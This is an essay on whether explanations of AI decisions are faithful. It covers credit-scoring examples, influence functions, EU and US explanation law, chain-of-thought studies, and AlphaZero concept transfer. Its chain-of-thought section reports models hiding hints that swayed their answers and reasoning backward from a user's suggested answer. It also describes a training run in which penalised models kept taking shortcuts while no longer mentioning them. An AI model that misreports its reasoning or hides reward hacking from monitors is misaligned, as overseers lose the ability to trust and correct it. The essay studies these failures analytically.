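The bank could instead show Omar the past applicants most like him. A program finds them by measuring the distance between his facts and theirs, or between the patterns of activity those facts produce inside a network. If most of those applicants defaulted, the refusal looks reasonable.

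The list of Omar's neighbours could faithfully explain the decision of a model that compares new cases with old ones, but not that of a model that looks up his exact profile, because the neighbours did not affect its answer. The choice of distance can also change the list. An applicant with two accounts is as close to Omar as one with four, but the first was approved and the second refused. A bank that wanted to look consistent would show him only the refused applicant.

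Looking for the training examples that most *influenced* the output is a different search. It asks which past cases, if they had been missing from training, would have changed Omar's score. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without each case in turn, which is hopeless for a large model. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model:

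change in Omar's score without case z ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of training cases. The list g_z gives, for each weight, how much the model's error on case z would change if that weight increased slightly. Leaving out z shifts the weights in a direction that increases this error. H is a table of how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the effect of leaving out z into a change in the weights. The list g gives how much Omar's score changes with each weight, so multiplying by it converts the change in the weights into points.

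The estimate can be close to the result of retraining, as in a model with a single weight w that predicts the same chance of default for everyone. The model was trained on ten borrowers, three of whom defaulted, so w = 0.3. If the error on each case is (w − y)²/2, where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, then H is 1 and g_z for a defaulter is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The formula predicts that removing one defaulter lowers w by 0.07. Retraining on the other nine borrowers lowers it by about 0.078, to 2/9.

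If each entry in a lookup table comes from one past record, the effect of removing a record doesn't have to be estimated, because only that record's entry disappears. "The bank has a record of someone with exactly your six facts, and that person defaulted" would then be a complete account of where the answer came from. If Omar finds this outrageous, he has reason to object to the bank's method, but not to the explanation.

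### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

A language model with 8 billion weights would need an H with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations, which they check on models small enough to retrain. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes one such test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, retrained 100 times on random halves of the training text. For each retrained model, the researchers add up the influence scores of the text it was trained on. They then check whether these totals rank the 100 models in the same order as their actual errors on a new passage.

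Influence estimates have often worked poorly for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed how much they counted. MAGIC, a newer method from 2025, predicts the effects of removing data far more accurately, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains. That could be practical for one disputed decision by a small model, but hardly for every answer a chatbot gives.

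Even a correct influence score can be misread. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question, one that often occurs alongside the feature the researcher cares about. Earlier work suggested that influence in language models largely follows surface structure and often fails to pick out the text that contains a fact. In one such study, Chang and colleagues traced facts in a model with 8 billion weights back to a training text of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An ordinary keyword search was better than influence scores at finding passages that stated the fact. The search is therefore more useful for checking whether the model's answer is true, but finding out why the model gave that answer requires influence scores, provided they are accurate.

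Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete explanation, and that a dishonest user could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

### Opposite advice for two similar applicants

Petra applies to the same bank as Omar. Her application is the same as his except that she has four credit accounts, and the bank refuses her too, with a score of 45.

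| | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 46 | 45 |
| Average effect of one more account nearby | −4.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Smallest change in accounts that leads to approval | Close one (54) | Open one (53) |
| Result of following the other's advice | 45, refused | 46, refused |

Every entry in this table is correct. But if Omar and Petra compare letters, they will reasonably conclude that one of the letters is wrong, and if Petra acts on Omar's letter, she will close an account without any benefit.

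This can't happen as easily with a model that follows a simple rule. If every additional account lowered the score by 4 points, Omar's explanation would also apply to Petra, and either of them could work out what a third applicant should do. With a case-based model, the explanation may be true only for the case it was computed for. The 2 points per income band still hold for both applicants, but Omar can't tell from his explanation that this part applies to Petra and the part about accounts doesn't.

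One remedy is to state how many cases an explanation covers. *Anchors* (2018), a follow-up to LIME by the same researchers, describes a method that searches for a rule that almost always determines the model's answer, whatever the other facts are, and reports how many cases the rule covers. In the part of the table we can see, having three or four accounts and an income in one of these two bands guarantees a refusal if the other four facts are the same as Omar's. That rule covers four profiles out of a million, while a rule about a more regular model might cover half of them.

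So coverage can be a practical test of whether we have learned anything about the model in general from a local explanation. When coverage is tiny, the explanation may be good for Omar, but a regulator who read a thousand like it would know about a thousand small patches of the table and very little about the rest.

### Precedents and nearest neighbours

Courts also justify decisions by their similarity to earlier cases, and many people accept this as a model of good reasoning. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had become ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who use its products, even if they bought them from somebody else. Three years later, the court applied this decision in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, where a man had developed a severe skin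 disease from chemicals left in woollen underwear.

Underwear and ginger beer are very different products. The manufacturer's lawyers argued that the cases also differed because the bottle had been sealed, so nobody could have interfered with its contents, while the underwear had passed through a shop in loose packets. The court replied that the seal did not matter, because the product reached the user with the same defect it had when it left the factory.

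A precedent therefore comes with reasons that determine which similarities matter, while a nearest neighbour comes only with its facts and outcome. The distance formula treats a shared postcode and a shared history of missed payments alike unless someone has weighted them differently. The losing side can also use a precedent's reasons to argue its case. A lawyer can accept the earlier decision and *distinguish* it by showing that the new case lacks a fact the decision depended on. Omar can't do this with his neighbours, because nobody has said which of their facts led to their refusals.

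Precedents also constrain judges, who have to identify a relevant difference before departing from a binding one. A model can approve one applicant and refuse a nearly identical one even when no one would call the differences between them relevant. A bank could try to prevent this by having a loan officer write reasons for a few hundred past decisions and requiring later decisions to be consistent with them. But the officer's reasons would explain the model's decisions only if the bank made the model follow them.

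The reasons judges give may also differ from what led them to their decisions, but those reasons are public, and later courts can hold the legal system to them.

### Whether people do better with the explanation

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues tested two of these kinds of explanation on 220 physicians. The physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Some saw the advice with the important part of the image highlighted, and others saw it with similar images from past cases.

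| Advice | Correct diagnoses with highlighting | Correct diagnoses with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting made good advice more effective, but neither kind of explanation protected the physicians from bad advice. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were also wrong.

The same problem appears with loans. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications with the help of an AI system. Some got explanations from a dashboard, and others could ask for them in a conversation. Those who used the conversation understood the system better, but both groups relied on it too much when it was wrong. Having a language model conduct the conversation increased this over-reliance. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of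 understanding.

Following an explanation of one decision is a different skill from predicting what the model will do on a new input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal gave five kinds of explanation to 32 students and collected over 2,100 predictions. The students first studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new inputs without any. One of the methods, LIME, raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points on records of people's work and education. None of the methods clearly helped on this task with film reviews.

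That test is demanding because an explanation of one case has to help with another, which doesn't happen with Omar and Petra. Plausibly, the model of work and education behaved regularly enough for local weights to carry over to other cases, while the meaning of a word in a film review depends more on the words around it. The study wasn't designed to test this, and it would be worth repeating with models whose regularity researchers control.

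Even an accurate view of a simple model can make its mistakes harder to notice. In a series of experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed some participants the exact weights of a model that priced apartments. Those who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its prices. But participants who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at.

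An explanation of one output is probably most useful for catching errors when the person can check part of it independently. Omar knows how many credit accounts he has, so if the number in the bank's letter is wrong, he can spot the mistake without understanding the model.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU decided what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like Omar's. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessor later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

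The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not remove the duty to explain. The court said it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

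This comes close to asking for a counterfactual, which a case-based model can supply. The bank could write to Omar: "We looked up your six facts in a table built from past borrowers. With two credit accounts instead of three, you would have been approved." The letter is faithful and short, and it can list the data used. Printing the table would fail, and "you have too many credit accounts" should fail too, because Petra's result shows that the bank applies no such principle.

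It is less certain whether a national court would accept the letter. The right exists so that people can contest a decision. Omar can use the letter to dispute his data, but he can't dispute the principle behind the decision because there isn't one. He could argue that the bank shouldn't decide loans without a principle. The lack of one may well be the most important thing for him to know, and a letter that gave only the counterfactual would leave it out.

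Using similar cases to explain a decision is also difficult because they contain other people's data. In the Austrian proceedings, a court-appointed expert wanted the assessor to list the scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that the customer could verify her own. The Court of Justice held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal third parties' data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

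The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people the right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a model's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

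Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 kept that date but delayed the rules classifying such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant refused today may therefore struggle to rely on Article 86 and would do better to use the GDPR.

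A case-based model could probably satisfy the article's wording. The system's role is easy to describe when the system is a table that decides everything. The "main elements of the decision" could be Omar's facts and the table entry they led to. However, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must also enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

### What American lenders must say

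US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The official interpretation published by the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, requires them to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Under the sample-form rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender can't just tick the nearest item on a standard form if it used a different factor.

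The CFPB's archived page *Innovation spotlight* applies this to AI, stating that lenders may not use technology for which they can't give accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular behind that statement on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The requirement to give accurate reasons remains because it is in the regulation itself.

A case-based model can meet this standard with explanations that help nobody. The bank could send Omar and Petra the same notice, giving "number of credit accounts" as the reason. Under the interpretation, the bank may do this, just as it may write "length of residence" when the real problem is "too short a period of residence". Omar needs fewer accounts and Petra needs more, but neither could tell that from the notice.

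The principal reason also depends on which comparison the bank uses. The official interpretation suggests comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. Both methods were designed for scorecards, in which every factor earns its own points. Omar's table has no separate points for accounts, so the bank would need something like SHAP to produce them. His main problem would then be his accounts under one comparison and his income under the other.

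Congress had hoped that lenders would give more informative reasons than this. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history in which consumers were supposed to benefit from learning that the reason was, for example, their *short* residence in the area or a *recent* change of job. Such reasons are useful because they show applicants what kind of change would help, and people assume that the same change would help everyone. A lender with a case-based model would have to add a counterfactual for each applicant and warn them not to pass it on, because it may not hold for others.

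## Does the reasoning a model writes out explain its answer?

A chatbot could write letters to Omar and Petra itself. When asked for reasons, a language model produces a few sentences in ordinary language, usually describing a method that the reader could apply to the next case. This is more convenient than a printout of weights or a lookup table, but the text may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

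A model can write out its reasoning before or after it answers. If a user asks for an explanation after the model has answered, the explanation can no longer affect that answer. Steps written before the answer, called a *chain of thought*, can influence it, because each word a language model writes depends partly on the words before it. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought.

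### Carrying the one

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. The substitute consists of *features*, units that are seldom active and often have a meaning a person can recognise. They then traced how the features affected one another.

The trace shows two kinds of parallel path. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. One of its features is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and, like an entry in a memorised addition table, it favours answers that end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

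To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The account therefore seems broadly right, but not in every detail.

Anthropic's researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through weight changes that made its answers more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method.

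A child could still learn to add from the explanation, and anyone can use it to confirm that 95 is right, but it is a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect mistakes on sums that involve carrying, whereas the mechanism in the trace should be prone to mistakes when its rough estimate falls about halfway between two numbers with the right last digit.

The better account took a lot of human work. A trace often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links even after the researchers discard its less important parts. They group the features by hand, and the two paths are their summary of the trace.

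### Working backwards from a hint

Steps written before an answer can mislead too. Anthropic's researchers gave the same model a problem in which it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the trace, it had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is really about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.)

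When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, the model's written steps changed to arrive at the new number. But on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the square root of 64 and got 8 whatever the user suggested. Both pieces of reasoning look like ordinary working, and a reader who saw only one version of each could not tell which was genuine.

### Hints that go unmentioned

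Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete explanation of the answer would mention it. Researchers can run this test on a large scale because it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 reasoning models with public weights, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted attempts, or about 29%.

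| Test | How often the model acknowledged a hint that changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, lowest of 12 models (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 models (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Young, all models, hints that appeal to consistency | 35.5% |
| Young, all models, hints that give someone's opinion | 53.9% |

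In the earlier study, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Young found that a model's training method and family predicted its score better than its size did.

The exact percentages depend on the classifier. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and for hints that give an opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large for this to explain, so some models do perform much better than others.

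People often read only the final answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in only 28.6% of the final answers, compared with about 87.5% of the chains of thought. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. I am less sure, because a final answer may be too brief to mention everything, and a keyword can appear in a chain of thought that doesn't admit the hint had any effect. Either way, people who read only the final answer usually aren't told about the hint.

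Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests don't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a wrong one. A network's computation is spread over many units, and a paragraph can't include all of it. When they gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the usual test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then tried other tests on the same cases.

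One of these tests replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the written steps had affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one. So some reasoning that never mentions the hint affects the answer, though by this test most of it usually doesn't.

They also had the models try each question repeatedly. Suppose n attempts arrive at the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k attempts picked at random mentions it is

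1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With less conspicuous hints, such as black squares beside the suggested answer, further attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the model had left the hint out for brevity.

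But a high figure at k = 16 is easy to reach, because a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally gets one explanation, so the relevant figure for them is 13%.

Their last argument is better. A hint can change the written steps, and the changed steps can then change the answer, even if they never mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that this happens, so the written steps can be part of what causes the answer. But they can still mislead the reader. In the cosine problem, writing 0.8 did lead the model to 4, but the text misrepresents where the 0.8 came from. To predict what the model will tell a user who suggests 3, a reader needs to know how the suggestion affects the steps, which the text doesn't show.

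### Penalising what the model writes

Developers could try to get more faithful explanations by training on the model's chain of thought. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google that suggests how this can go wrong. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good grade without doing the task properly) also applied to the chain of thought.

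*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Words to do with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the chain of thought, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was a single small run and not part of any released model, but the result isn't surprising, since a model can avoid such a penalty by writing differently while solving the task as before. Similarly, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to exploit hints during training acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

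A reward for explanations that people like could have the same effect. People like general reasons, and a case-based solution may not have any.

### When the steps do part of the work

Chain of thought can also be necessary for reaching an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those on which it merely tends to. Some tasks require it because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing the next piece of text. A model that can't work out 47 × 86 × 39 in one go can write down 4,042 for the first product and then multiply that by 39 to get 157,638, so the written 4,042 is part of the computation.

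We can check this by changing the written reasoning. If someone changes 4,042 to 4,052 and the model's answer changes to 158,028, the model was using the number it had written. If the answer stays at 157,638, either the written working didn't affect the answer or the model corrected for the mistake. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models and inserted errors into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

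When a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, a reader can check each step, find the first mistake and reuse the method. The steps don't explain how the model multiplied 47 by 86 to get 4,042. It may have used a bag of heuristics, but a reader can check the product without knowing that.

The need for written steps depends on the model as well as the problem, and it is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task would take a person if that OpenAI model has an even chance of completing it with no written steps. The length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anything from 8 minutes to an hour. A model like that may not need to write down the 4,042, and if it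 does so anyway, the number may be much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

Lyu and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement, in which the model turns the question into a short computer program and an ordinary computer runs it. We then know exactly what produced the answer, but we understand no better than before why the model wrote that program rather than another. Many questions also can't be put in this form.

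A model's written steps are least informative when the answer is a memorised fact. A model that has stored the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball can retrieve it in one pass through its layers, without a chain of thought. If a user asks how it got the answer, the faithful reply would be that the fact was stored in its weights. The model might instead write that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, which is true but may have played no part in producing the answer.

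### Stockings and swinging cords

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all of them denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

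Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment from 1931 that closely resembles the tests with hints. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it moving. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not report the hint. One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

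Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgment, so they give the reason that seems most plausible. Outsiders who guess at the causes tend to come up with the same reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described carrying the one. Their explanation also fits Michie and Hayes-Michie's observation that experts are confident they can state their rules and are usually mistaken. But the shoppers had no good reason to give, because the stockings were identical, so the study doesn't show that people never know why they do things. Someone who has just done a long multiplication on paper can report the steps accurately.

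I think it is reasonable to demand more of a model's explanations than we do of people's, partly because a model's are easier to test. Maier couldn't return a person to the moment before the cord moved and see whether they would have solved the problem anyway. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one thing each time. People are also held to the reasons they give. Colleagues will notice if a doctor gives one reason on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday, and a judge's reasons constrain later courts, but the reasons a model writes for one user need not affect what it tells the next.

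How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the text for. A reader can check a mathematician's proof without knowing how the mathematician found it, and the same is true of a model's proof. A refused borrower is in a weaker position, because the reason given is a claim about how the bank decides, which the bank can check but the borrower can't check alone. If a chatbot had told both Omar and Petra to close an account, the bank could run Petra's application again with one fewer account and find out, before posting anything, that her letter was wrong.

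## Can people be taught what a model has learned?

People can learn from a machine that gives no reasons, as Peter Leko did by playing against a table of correct chess moves. A trained network may also contain ideas that nobody has put into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach the ideas to some of the world's best chess players.

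### A direction inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to follow promising lines of play.

Chess players already know some of what AlphaZero learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers.

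Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts. They represented each concept as a *vector*, a list with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activity by its number and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. We can also picture the vector as a direction, with the score measuring how far the layer's activity extends along it.

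To find a vector, the researchers compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it considered. If z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of the worse one, they look for the vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The concept therefore has to be at least as strong in the better line all the way along. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is the other way round. Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers to zero, so that the concept depends on few units. (A vector of nothing but zeros would meet the condition without meaning anything, so the search has to exclude it.)

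Suppose a layer has three units. Their activity is (2, 5, 1) and then (4, 5, 0) in the preferred line, and (1, 5, 3) and then (1, 6, 2) in the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) separates the two lines because it gives the preferred line scores of 2 and 4 and the worse line scores of 1 and 1. The vector (0, 0, −1) also separates them. Schut and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves.

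### New to people and teachable to a network

Many of these vectors stood for well-known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The researchers first checked whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector they collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line shows the concept more strongly than a worse line does. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

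The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took the main directions of the network's activity in AlphaZero's games and in human games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. The filter measures what people have played rather than what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass.

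The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, which left about 17 of every 1,000. The concepts that were removed are not necessarily unteachable, because some were probably ideas that people or earlier versions of AlphaZero already had.

### Four grandmasters

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

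| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper lists +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match the scores it gives.) The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error of 0.12. If we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Such a gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

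The paper describes no control group of players, although the student networks had one, trained on random positions. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines in positions unrelated to the concepts on the test. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the players learned 13 concepts or one general lesson, such as "the right answer is probably a move that looks wrong". Schut and colleagues accept that such a lesson may explain part of the improvement, but they think players at this level are less susceptible because they search for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but the player who first scored 0 out of 12 had plenty of room to benefit from it.

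The study is presented as a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that elite players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions after studying a few examples. It didn't test whether they played better chess afterwards.

### A lesson without words

The players never saw a name or description for any concept, and the method doesn't produce one. They learned from worked examples, as chess pupils often do.

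In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king.

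The grandmaster who saw these puzzles explained the queen move well, listing what it prevented, what it protected and which later advance it supported. After training, this player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. But explaining one move is different from stating what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues described the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, though they admit that this may not capture it. The description would fit many good chess moves, so a player with only the description would hardly know where to move the bishop.

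The players may therefore have learned a transferable strategy that they can pass on only by showing someone else the same puzzles. Or they may have learned several narrower patterns that AlphaZero's vector happens to group together. The study used four test puzzles per concept, which is too few to tell which is true.

### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more players. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. From 2017, anyone could download programs that played better than any human.

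*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It uses KataGo, a free program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play barely changed for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

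They also recorded the move at which each game first differed from every previous game in their data. After 2016 this happened earlier in the game, and the new moves were better. The next table compares the quality of moves on the researchers' index with that of a familiar move before superhuman AI, adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
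|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| New move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Leaving the known sequences used to cost a player 0.61 points on average, and afterwards it cost only about 0.09.

Professionals could have produced this result by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's choices also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

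These tests rule out memorising whole games better than they rule out memorising parts of games. Much of Go happens in one corner at a time, so a player can reuse a memorised corner sequence even when the position on the whole board is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice can also be one the player has seen the program recommend.

The study used only the first 60 moves of each game, and its critics disagree with it about the later moves. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, concludes from the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that AI has had very little effect on human performance. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, apparently by the same writer, argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still imitate what they have memorised. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human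 Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves and also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions.

Gains early in the game are what we would expect from memorising, but they don't prove it, because general principles about where to place the first stones might also be easier to learn from a machine than the long calculations that decide a mid-game fight.

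### Students who thought they understood

*How Go players disempower themselves to AI* also describes an online Go school where its writer taught. About half the students had used AI in at least one practice game against another student, and about one in ten did so regularly, although no prizes were at stake. Students who admitted it said they had kept control of their play and the program had only helped them express their own ideas.

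The writer compares these amateurs to mathematics students who follow every line of a proof and then fail an exam with unfamiliar questions. A comment under the post points out that recognising a good move a program has just shown you is much easier than finding it yourself, and that how obvious the move looks afterwards doesn't measure what you have learned. This is one teacher's experience, and many of the amateurs were copying moves rather than studying them, so it may not apply to professionals.

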